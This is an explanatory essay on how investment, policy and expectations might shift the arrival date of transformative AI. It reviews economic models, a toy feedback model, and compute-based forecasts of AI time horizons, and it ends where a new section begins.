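# Endogenous AI timelines: how investment, policy and expectations can change when transformative AI arrives

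## The arrival date as an assumption and as an outcome

In an endogenous AI timeline, the date when transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) arrives depends partly on what people do because they expect it. TAI means AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Investors who expect TAI soon may pay for more chips and research. Households may save more or less. Rival companies and states may speed up development, and governments may intervene to slow them down. Some of these responses could bring the date nearer and others could push it back, and a change in the date would in turn change what people expect.

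Most economic models of TAI take the arrival date from an outside forecast and are used to work out how people would respond to it. They leave out how those responses could change the date. This is fine for many questions, such as what would happen to interest rates if everyone came to expect TAI within twenty years. But these models can't be used to study whether a tax, a pause or an investment boom would change when TAI arrives, because nothing in them can affect the date.

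### What counts as transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that precipitates a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in several ways. It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, in 2016, at roughly the cost of human workers. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as with surveillance or autonomous weapons. Karnofsky wanted a broader concept than artificial general intelligence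 (AGI), a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, so a system that transformed a couple of sciences but was useless at everything else could still count.

Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition think it describes a much smaller change than it does, partly because they hear so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

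It is still hard to say how we would know whether TAI had arrived. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone compared the definitions then in use and found problems with each. Defining TAI by economically useful work sets only a lower bound on how much change counts, and it is unclear which work is economically useful. Comparing its effects to the industrial revolution is more specific, but it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change on that scale.

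Economists need a definition of TAI that they can put in an equation, and they have chosen different ones. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines TAI as technology that either pushes growth in world GDP above 30% a year, if the AI does what people want, or causes human extinction, if it does not. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) defines it as AI with a large and sustained impact on living standards, and allows for the possibility that AI slows growth. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year when TAI arrives, and AI replaces all human labour at the same time.

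These differences matter more once the date can move, because investment may bring one threshold closer without doing much for another. Someone could invent AGI without the economy changing much, and Maresca counts that outcome among the cases in which TAI never arrives. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a related possibility, in which AI systems might keep getting better at the narrow job of improving AI algorithms while the broad abilities that raise economic output lag behind. More research money would then bring forward the date of some very impressive systems but have a much weaker effect on the date of 30% growth. Maresca's own inputs contain a small mismatch of this kind, because he takes some of his probabilities from a question about the date of AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus and uses them as the probabilities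 of an immediate economic transformation.

### Timelines and arrival probabilities

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which TAI arrives. People often quote a single year, which loses most of the information. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI very soon. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own distribution, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of technological progress, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

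Most of the models work with a slightly different quantity, the arrival probability, which is the chance that TAI arrives in the coming year given that it has not arrived yet. Ord's breakdown of Kokotajlo's timeline by American presidential term shows why that condition matters. It gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. The 35% is the chance as of today. If the next term begins without TAI, the 28% is ruled out, and the chance of arrival in that term becomes 35 out of the remaining 72, or about 49%. If that term also passes without TAI, the chance for the following one is 13 out of 37, or about 35%. The arrival probability is the same calculation done a year at a time, and it can rise for a while and then fall even though the forecaster has not changed his mind.

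If the arrival probability is the same every year, the average wait is one divided by that probability, so at 5% a year it is 20 years. The median wait is shorter (14 years in this example) because a few very long waits pull the average up. The examples below use the average because it makes the arithmetic easy, but it is a crude summary of a timeline.

### What a fixed date buys and what it hides

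An exogenous arrival date is one that the modeller sets outside the model, either as a single date or as a distribution of dates, so nothing people do in the model changes it. The model calculates an endogenous date from the choices those people make.

Maresca, who is at New York University, takes the arrival date as given and says so. In his model, households save because those that are richer when TAI arrives will control more of the AI labour that replaces human workers. All households hold the same beliefs about the date. To construct these beliefs, Maresca supposes that TAI requires an uncertain number of technical breakthroughs and that each month offers one chance of achieving one. This gives him a smooth distribution over months, which he adds up into years and cuts off after sixty years, assigning the remaining probability to TAI never arriving. He picks the parameters so that one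 version roughly matches the published forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and another matches the Metaculus forecast. As years pass without TAI, households rule those years out and shift their probability to the remaining possibilities.

In Maresca's model, the monthly chance of a breakthrough does not depend on the number of researchers, the amount of computing power or whether there is a moratorium. More researchers or computing power ought to raise that chance, and a moratorium ought to lower it.

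He acknowledges that the pace of AI development likely depends on private research spending and policy, and that these could move together with households' expectations. He thinks this is especially plausible at high values of λ, the parameter that governs how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its relative wealth, because wealthier people would then expect outsized gains. He defends the fixed date as tractable and as a way to isolate the effect of beliefs on behaviour.

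The defence is good but limited. In each year when TAI might arrive, the economy's path splits into one branch where it arrives and another where it doesn't. With a sixty-year cut-off there are at most 61 paths, one for each possible arrival year and one where TAI never arrives. Maresca starts at a distant final period, where the economy has settled down, and works backwards to find what households do in each earlier year. He already knows the arrival probability at every step. If it depended on investment, he would have to solve for both together, because people's investment also depends on the probability. Economists can do this, usually by guessing the probabilities, computing the investment that follows, and revising the guess until the two agree, but it takes more work and there may be more than one answer.

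A fixed date also allows clean comparisons. When Maresca raises λ and interest rates change, he knows the cause is competition over AI labour, not a shift in the date. When he replaces Cotra's forecast with the Metaculus one, he changes only beliefs.

Fixing the arrival date causes problems when the results are used to think about policy, or about a world in which beliefs have changed a lot. Forecasters on Metaculus presumably already account for how much companies will invest and what governments will do. If so, they are forecasting the outcome of the loop, and their forecast holds only as long as their expectations about investment and policy do. Suppose a government heavily taxes income from AI labour. A modeller with a fixed date would compute how saving changes but leave the timeline unchanged, even though the tax removes one of the reasons to fund AI research. This problem is related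 to the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's warning that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

Maresca's households accumulate capital in anticipation of TAI, but none of that capital pays for anything that would bring TAI closer. The model, as he solves it, also cannot represent the case he worries about most, in which wealthy households pour money into AI research. He gives every household the same initial wealth, so they all make the same choices and none becomes richer than the others. Letting the arrival date respond to total investment would therefore not be enough, because the model would also need wealthy investors. His suggestions for future work include unequal wealth, differing beliefs, a more gradual takeoff and households that learn from observed breakthroughs. Learning from breakthroughs would change what households believe about the arrival date,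 but not the date itself.

### Investment, beliefs and the loop between them

A model can make the arrival date depend on investment, or make behaviour depend on beliefs about the date, without including a closed loop in which those beliefs change the date. These three relations are easy to confuse.

If a legislature fixed spending on AI research for the next thirty years and nobody else funded any, the arrival date of TAI would still depend on investment, since a bigger budget would bring it sooner. But people's expectations would not affect the date, because they could not change the budget. Part of the model in Cunningham and colleagues has roughly this structure. Better AI raises economic output, or the revenue of a single AI company, and the extra income pays for more computing power, which makes AI better still. The computing stock grows one-for-one with output, regardless of what people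 expect. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model that joins AI development to the wider economy, comes closer to a full loop between expectations and the arrival date, since investment responds to AI progress and an add-on module covers what investors expect.

The opposite case is a belief that changes behaviour without changing the date. Chow and colleagues argue that people who expect TAI soon will save less. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have even less. Either way, real interest rates should rise. Andrews and Farboodi use the same logic in reverse to infer beliefs from bond prices. They find that yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around the release dates of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. In a simplified version of their model, this means that investors either cut the annual probability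 they assigned to human extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.13 percentage points, or came to expect slower growth. (Extinction and abundance have the same effect on bond prices because financial assets stop mattering in both.) If this interpretation is right, news about AI changes beliefs, and those beliefs change what people will pay for a bond. But the arrival date in the model is random and bond buyers cannot influence it, so the finding is evidence that beliefs affect behaviour but not evidence about whether behaviour affects the date.

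A belief about when TAI will arrive can change the arrival date only if it changes behaviour that affects AI development. A family that takes longer holidays because it expects to be rich in 2040 has no direct effect on AI research. But if enough families save less, interest rates rise and data centres cost more to finance, which may slow research slightly. Maresca's competition for AI labour has the opposite effect, because it gives households a reason to save more. So economic theory alone is not enough to determine whether a belief in early TAI raises or lowers the money available for building it.

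*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes the whole loop in words. Expectations of future productivity support valuations and financial commitments, which determine how much infrastructure companies build and how quickly. The infrastructure affects what AI can do, which feeds back into expectations. This description is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the loop is strong, weak or negligible, and people dispute at least two of its links.

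One dispute is about how closely investment follows beliefs about when TAI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats big technology companies' infrastructure spending as an implicit forecast of AGI, but cautions that a company may spend heavily without thinking TAI is close, because falling behind a competitor that built it would be a disaster. If that is the main motive, spending could rise a lot even if beliefs changed little.

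The other dispute is about whether the investment produces progress. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) contends that shared belief in AGI shapes investment and policy, often without delivering anything tangible. If investment produced no progress, beliefs could change how much is invested without changing the arrival date. There are measurements of how much progress extra computing power produces. The general claim that AI has made no tangible progress since 2023 is hard to defend, but it is much harder to dismiss the narrower worry that the next dollar of spending brings the arrival date forward by less than investors suppose.

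### A toy model of the loop

The model below illustrates why the strength of each link matters. Its numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy, so it is not evidence about how the world works.

Start with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one per cent change in another. Suppose that when people's believed arrival probability rises by 1%, investment in AI rises by 0.75%, and that when investment rises by 1%, the actual arrival probability rises by 0.4%. (These are proportional changes, so a 1% rise takes an arrival probability of 5% to 5.05%.) Multiply the two and a 1% rise in the belief leads to a 0.3% rise in the actual probability. Governments may respond to the same belief by slowing development down. Call the size of that response the policy brake: the percentage by which government action cuts the arrival probability when the believed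 probability rises by 1%. The feedback strength is then

$$s = (\text{arrival probability to investment} \times \text{investment to belief}) - (\text{policy brake to belief})$$

where each term is an elasticity. If $h$ is the actual arrival probability, $b$ the believed one, $a$ a constant and $u$ an outside shock such as a technical breakthrough, then

$$\ln h = a + s \ln b + u.$$

Now assume rational expectations, meaning that beliefs prove correct and $b = h$. Collecting terms gives $\ln h = (a + u)/(1 - s)$. The feedback multiplies the shock's effect on $\ln h$ by $1/(1-s)$.

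Suppose TAI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and a breakthrough directly raises that by a tenth, to 5.5%. Without any feedback, the average wait drops from 20 years to 18.2. With $s = 0.3$, investors respond to the higher probability by spending more, which makes TAI another 2.9% more likely. That increase prompts more spending, which adds about 0.9%, then 0.3%, and so on, until the arrival probability settles at about 5.73% a year.

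A brake of 0.8 makes $s$ equal to 0.3 − 0.8, or −0.5. Each round now partly undoes the one before it, and the probability settles at about 5.33%.

| Case | Feedback strength (s) | Arrival probability | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | – | 5.00% | 20.0 years |
| Breakthrough, no feedback | 0 | 5.50% | 18.2 years |
| Breakthrough, investment responds | 0.3 | 5.73% | 17.5 years |
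| Breakthrough, investment and policy respond | −0.5 | 5.33% | 18.8 years |

The differences are modest. Feedback through investment shortens the average wait by about nine months, which is tiny next to an 80% interval that runs from 3 years to 100. Anyone who thinks the true feedback strength is around 0.3 can reasonably treat the arrival date as fixed for many purposes. This becomes less reasonable as $s$ approaches one. At 0.9 the multiplier is ten, and the same breakthrough would raise the arrival probability to about 13% and cut the average wait to under eight years, though it would be unreasonable to assume that the elasticities stay constant over so large a change. At one or above, the successive rounds of feedback no longer shrink, and the formula cannot be used to calculate their total effect.

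Feedback also amplifies setbacks. If a chip shortage directly lowered the arrival probability by a tenth, the average wait would lengthen to 22.2 years with no feedback, and to about 23.2 years with $s = 0.3$ because investors would lose some enthusiasm.

However strong the brake is, it cannot push the date later than it would have been without the breakthrough. If it did, people would correctly believe that TAI had become less likely than before, and the government would have no reason to brake harder. A policy that responds only to the expected date can therefore offset most of a shock but never all of it. To do more, a government would have to respond to something else, such as the breakthrough itself, or keep its restrictions in place after the expected date moved back.

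Earlier published work by Cunningham and colleagues also multiplies elasticities in this way. They draw AI progress as a network in which each arrow carries an elasticity, multiply the elasticities along each loop and, in their simpler models, add the products. If the total is greater than one, AI progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs. They use loops through algorithms, computing power, data and income to study whether progress speeds up over time, whereas the toy loop runs through beliefs and shows how far a single shock moves the arrival probability. The two thresholds of one are mathematically related, but an estimate of one total is not an estimate of the other.

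### When two different beliefs are both correct

If the feedback strength is constant and below one, only one belief about the arrival probability can be correct. But real investment doesn't respond smoothly to expectations. A company either builds a giant data centre or doesn't, and a small shift in expectations can change its decision.

Suppose investors build only if they believe the probability of arrival is at least 10% a year, since otherwise the payoff is too far off. Suppose also that the true probability is 4% a year if they do not build and 12% if they do. If everyone believes 4%, nobody builds, so the belief is correct and the average wait is 25 years. If everyone believes 12%, they all build, so that belief is also correct, and the average wait is 8.3 years. Any other shared belief would be wrong. For example, if everyone believes 7%, nobody builds and the true probability is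 4%.

In this example, two forecasters could agree on every fact about chips, algorithms and construction costs, yet one could predict 25 years and the other 8.3 without either making a mistake, because they disagree about which belief investors will settle on. If each investor is small, none can change the outcome alone. An investor who builds while the others don't has spent money on building in a world where TAI is still 25 years away.

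This depends on the numbers. If building raised the probability only to 9%, investors who believed 10% would build, but their belief would prove too high, and 4% would be the only self-confirming belief. Self-confirming timelines require a response that is both large and sudden. Whether AI investment responds that way is an open question, and the example is not evidence that it does. The example does show that a model with a fixed arrival date rules out self-confirming timelines by assumption.

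### Delays, learning and disagreement

In the toy model, money becomes capability at once, but companies need years to build data centres and power plants. With a three-year construction delay, the arrival probability in the example above stays at 4% for three years and then rises to 12%. The average wait on the optimistic path becomes about 10.3 years instead of 8.3. The delay also makes the investors' decision harder, because they have to guess what the probability will be when the building is finished, by which time investor sentiment may have changed, rather than just whether it is above 10% today.

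The toy model also assumes that people know the right probability, so they learn nothing from a year without TAI. Real investors are unsure of the probability and can learn from waiting. Someone who initially thinks the annual probability is equally likely to be 4% or 12% should, after ten years without TAI, put about 70% on the lower figure. Investment may fall as investors update in this way, which would lengthen the wait. Investors may also draw the wrong conclusion for quite a long time and spend accordingly, whereas the multiplier $1/(1-s)$ assumes that their beliefs are already accurate.

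Disagreement is probably the toy model's most serious omission, because investors and regulators may hold different beliefs about AI. Maresca points out that his two forecasts come from people who follow AI closely, and that the average household probably thinks differently and may well expect life to go on as it is. In the toy model, a single belief drives both investment and the brake. If investors and regulators can hold separate beliefs, the average wait is 17.5 years when only investors learn of the breakthrough, because the brake never tightens, and about 19 years when only regulators learn of it.

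## How far more or less investment moves the date

The toy model linked investment to the arrival probability with an invented elasticity of 0.4. Nobody has measured the real elasticity, since TAI has not arrived and nobody can rerun the past decade with half the money. Researchers can instead assume a path of spending, work out how fast AI would improve along it, and estimate when it would pass some milestone. The milestones are technical, such as completing a month-long programming task or replacing all of a company's programmers, so even a perfect estimate would not show how long the economy takes to change afterwards.

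### From money to progress

AI companies spend their research money mostly on computing power and people. Some of the computing power trains the models they release. Much of the rest is used to test researchers' ideas in experiments, usually on a smaller scale. The ideas that work become better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same amount of training. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company finds a way to train the same model with half the computing power, it doubles its effective compute without buying more chips.

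Additional investment brings diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further gain in efficiency takes more work. Extra researchers have to wait for the same machines, and extra machines are not much use without good ideas to test. It is unclear how far researchers and compute can substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers from two reasonable methods. When the estimate counted all research compute, researchers looked like a good substitute for it, but when it allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, companies seemed to need both together.

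### Why task length might follow compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the clearest attempt to estimate from a spending path when AI will reach particular milestones. The milestones are defined by time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

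Let $Y$ be the time horizon, $C$ training compute, $E$ experiment compute and $A$ the efficiency of algorithms. The model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\theta}$$

The first equation makes the time horizon depend only on effective compute, through some function $F$. In the second, experiments improve algorithms, and $\beta$ sets how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms get better. (The paper writes λ for $\theta$, but λ already stands for Maresca's wealth sensitivity.)

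Dividing the second equation by $A$ gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to $E^{\theta}/A^{\beta}$. That ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow at the same pace, so algorithms settle into growing $\theta/\beta$ times as fast as experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this takes only months when compute is growing as quickly as it has been. If training and experiment compute both grow at a rate $g$, the time horizon then grows at the rate

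$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\theta}{\beta}\right)g$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute when algorithms don't change.

Historically, the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which is possible in this model only if $\varepsilon$ was constant too. If $\varepsilon$ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

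The algebra is fine, but two straight lines are weak evidence of cause. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6 times a year, and an explanation based partly on staff growth would fit the same lines. Whitfill and colleagues therefore examine two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay nearly the same while the training compute varies. They find that time horizon rises with compute at a roughly constant elasticity of about 0.45. By that estimate, doubling training compute alone lengthens the tasks a model can do by 37%. This evidence is useful, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. It comes from only two families, most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the curve shows signs of flattening at the top.

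They also try adding human researchers to the equation for algorithms. If compute growth halves while hiring continues as before, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Leaving out human researchers therefore makes little difference, though leaving out AI researchers may matter much more.

### The OpenAI forecast

Whitfill and colleagues project future compute from OpenAI's own spending projection to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assume that the computing power a dollar buys keeps improving at its past rate. In this projection, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and then slows. After 2030 they hold growth at its 2029–2030 rate.

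AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability by 2029 if compute had kept growing at its old rate, but not until 2033 if compute grows as OpenAI projects. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years instead of four.

The harder milestone slips further because more of the progress needed to reach it comes after the slowdown starts. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 takes two years instead of one and arrives in 2030, while one due in 2032 takes eight years instead of four and arrives in 2036. If the elasticity also falls as models grow, as the flattening may indicate, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

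All of this assumes that AI systems can speed up research only by using more compute. In the main model, experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms, so adding any number of AI researchers would contribute nothing. If compute stopped growing, ideas would keep getting harder to find and progress would dwindle. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues say so, and they offer the forecast only for a world where compute remains the bottleneck. The 2033 date is therefore little reassurance to anyone who thinks AI will soon do most AI research.

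### What 2026 did to the inputs

OpenAI's spending plans have grown a lot since then. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion in February and a figure of $856 billion in a July presentation. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, gives an intermediate figure of $750 billion. These increases may seem to suggest that the slowdown will no longer happen.

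It probably isn't, because the forecast depends on how fast compute grows, and a larger total can still grow slowly. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the $856 billion covers the five years from 2026 and starts from that $50 billion, spending has to rise by only about 65% a year. Chips improve by roughly 30% a year for the same money, so computing power would slightly more than double each year. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. Under the proportional rule, the time horizon would then grow a little over half as fast as it did at fourfold growth. Under the February plan, it would grow a little under half as fast.

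This calculation is rough because the totals include the cost of serving customers, whereas Whitfill and colleagues count only research and training. OpenAI also does not have all the money yet. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* says that the company is on track to run out by 2028 of the cash it raised in March.

The time horizon has also grown faster than the trend in the paper. In its January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, well under seven months. Faster growth would shorten the delays, because models would reach longer time horizons before compute growth slows. It also fits poorly with a theory in which the time horizon and training compute grow in proportion, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still reports training compute growing about fivefold a year, close to the rate Whitfill and colleagues cite for earlier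 years.

One possible explanation is that companies changed how they used their compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks) takes up a sizable share of spending. While that share is small, a company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its whole budget, but it can only do this once.

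The other explanation is that AI has started to speed up AI research, which the model leaves out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this inside one company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

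A good objection to that attribution is that experiment compute may have risen at the same time, because a company whose researchers become more productive with AI has every reason to buy more machines to test their extra ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Allowing for the extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. This restores some of the role that Whitfill and colleagues give to compute, but AI's share is still well above the zero that their main model requires.

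Some problems with the horizon measurements matter little here because the forecasts depend on growth rates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, if the horizons are overstated by a factor of 2.3, a milestone would arrive only about five months later than forecast.

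Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that lengthening the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The historical ratio of horizon growth to compute growth partly reflects that easier stretch, so it may overstate how much added compute would lengthen horizons for month-long tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, citing OpenAI's real internal tasks, on which the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. New measurements are unlikely to settle this soon, because METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are getting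 harder to measure.

### Letting AI do some of the research

The AI Futures Model keeps compute as a bottleneck but lets AI contribute labour. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages: AI automates coding, then research taste (choosing experiments and learning from them), and then keeps improving itself once human researchers can no longer contribute. The first stage matters most for the date. It ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires, then calculates when a company would have that much.

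Software improves with research effort, which depends on experiment compute, human and AI coding labour, and research taste. Drawing on interviews and surveys of AI researchers, the model's builders estimate that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. That is an elasticity of about 0.4 (the toy model's invented value is the same by coincidence), so doubling experiment compute raises research effort by around 32%. This increase speeds up software progress only temporarily, because ideas get harder to find sooner.

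Experiment compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, even with an elasticity of only 0.4, because it has been growing around threefold a year. The builders expect that growth to slow to about twofold a year by 2030 if AGI has not arrived. When they replaced an earlier version of their model, assuming slower growth in compute and labour pushed back the forecast date for a superhuman coder by about a year. Adding experiment compute to a model that had included only labour pushed it back by about another year.

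A more drastic test stops compute growth altogether. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, prefers parameters under which the Automated Coder arrives in 2030. If both training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039, about nine years later. If they stop growing at the start of 2029, it arrives in March 2031, a delay of only about a year.

The gap between nine years and one comes from the timing of the halt. When growth stops, a company keeps the compute it already has, so the loss builds up only as it goes without the machines it would have bought. A halt in 2029 comes too close to Automated Coder to delay it much, but it still lengthens the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1.3 years to about 4.

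### A tenfold cut

Simulations in 2026 with a modified AI Futures Model compared two companies at the same level of capability. One freezes its research compute and labour. The other cuts its compute for training, experiments and AI researchers to a tenth and freezes it there. The second company takes about 6 times as long as the first to reach later milestones, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

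The modified version applies a new algorithm only to training done after its discovery. Models like this one and GATE usually calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training compute a company has ever used by the quality of its current algorithms, which makes a tenfold cut hard to represent. If a modeller divides the accumulated total by ten, the company loses most of its best model's training overnight. If the modeller leaves the total alone, every new algorithm also improves training runs that finished years ago, so the cut seems to have almost no effect. The modification avoids both problems.

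The slowdown then unfolds as follows. With a tenth of the machines, new training adds to capability only a tenth as fast, so progress immediately drops tenfold. It recovers somewhat as better algorithms make each remaining machine worth more. But those algorithms now arrive more slowly, since at an elasticity of 0.4 research effort has fallen by a factor of 2.5. And the smaller company needs better algorithms than the larger one to reach the same capability, which means it has to find harder ideas. Using $\theta$ for the elasticity of research effort and $\beta$ for how quickly ideas get harder, as above, the long-run slowdown is

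$$N = 10^{(\theta+\beta)/(1+\beta)}$$

Progress slows by a factor of 2.5, from lost research effort, if ideas hardly get harder to find ($\beta$ close to zero), and by nearly the full factor of ten if they get harder to find very quickly.

Replacing the 10 in the formula with a 2 gives the effect of halving compute. The parameters that produce a sixfold slowdown for a tenfold cut produce a slowdown of about 1.7 times for a halving. If a milestone was ten years away with compute held constant, halving compute would put it about 17 years away, and doubling compute would bring it to about six. The formula assumes the same elasticity for cuts of any size, which is more plausible for a halving than for a tenfold cut. It also assumes that the company never has to train a model from scratch, and a cut would slow progress more if it did.

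### Why money cannot buy speed at once

These calculations start with compute, but investment takes time to turn into compute. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimate how long a company has to wait at each scale of investment.

| Investment in compute | What the company waits for | Wait |
|---|---|---|
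| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

They conclude that each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when they wrote, and at its rate of growth then, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Accounting for the longer lead times, they expect that cluster around 2035.

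Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, so a company that ordered everything at once would wait less than two extra years. Most of the five-year slip therefore seems to come from the argument's other assumption, that investors won't order everything at once. They pay for one stage, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next, so longer construction also delays each decision. Investors who were already convinced would lose less time.

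Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate is uncertain. Elsewhere, the article puts the extra wait at eight months per tenfold increase but says it could be four months. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. The argument also applies to a company's total stock of compute, so a company can keep its training runs growing for another year or two by giving them a larger share of that compute.

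A single company that doubles its budget can outbid others for existing chips, but if every company doubles its budget, they mostly bid up the price until factories make more. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that chip rental prices had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can still grow by taking a larger share. But if they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

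### Doubling and halving

| Change in compute | Basis | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate halves for good | Whitfill and colleagues | Remaining wait doubles |
| One-off halving, then fourfold annual growth resumes | Same model | Milestones about 6 months later |
| Growth stops at the start of 2027 | AI Futures Model | Automated Coder 9 years later |
| Growth stops at the start of 2029 | AI Futures Model | Automated Coder about 1 year later |
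| Halved and then frozen | Formula for the tenfold cut | 1.7 times the wait with frozen compute |
| Cut to a tenth and then frozen | Modified AI Futures Model | 6 times the wait with frozen compute |

The results seem to conflict mostly because they answer different questions. The six-month figure applies when compute quadruples every year, which means it doubles every six months. A company that loses half its compute is then back where it was six months ago, and grows at the old pace from there. If compute doubled only once a year, a one-off halving would delay the date by a full year. If compute is frozen, no growth makes up for the loss, so the same halving lengthens the entire wait. An extra dollar therefore brings the date forward more when compute is growing slowly than when it is growing quickly.

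The models also have a real disagreement about labour. If compute stopped growing, progress in the model of Whitfill and colleagues would eventually fade to almost nothing. In the AI Futures Model, it would slow by a factor of about four, because human and AI researchers would keep contributing. The evidence from Anthropic favours some role for AI labour but doesn't show that it could sustain progress by itself.

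Cuts can also take effect faster than increases. A company can switch off half its machines immediately, but it needs time to build new data centres. Doubling investment does little in the first year beyond moving chips from one owner to another, and its full effect may take two to five years to appear. The toy model's elasticity therefore can't be a single number. For an increase in investment, it starts near zero and grows as data centres are built. For a lasting cut in compute, it could reach about 0.8, the exponent behind the sixfold slowdown, if the arrival probability changes in proportion to the speed of progress.

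## Models that solve for investment and automation together

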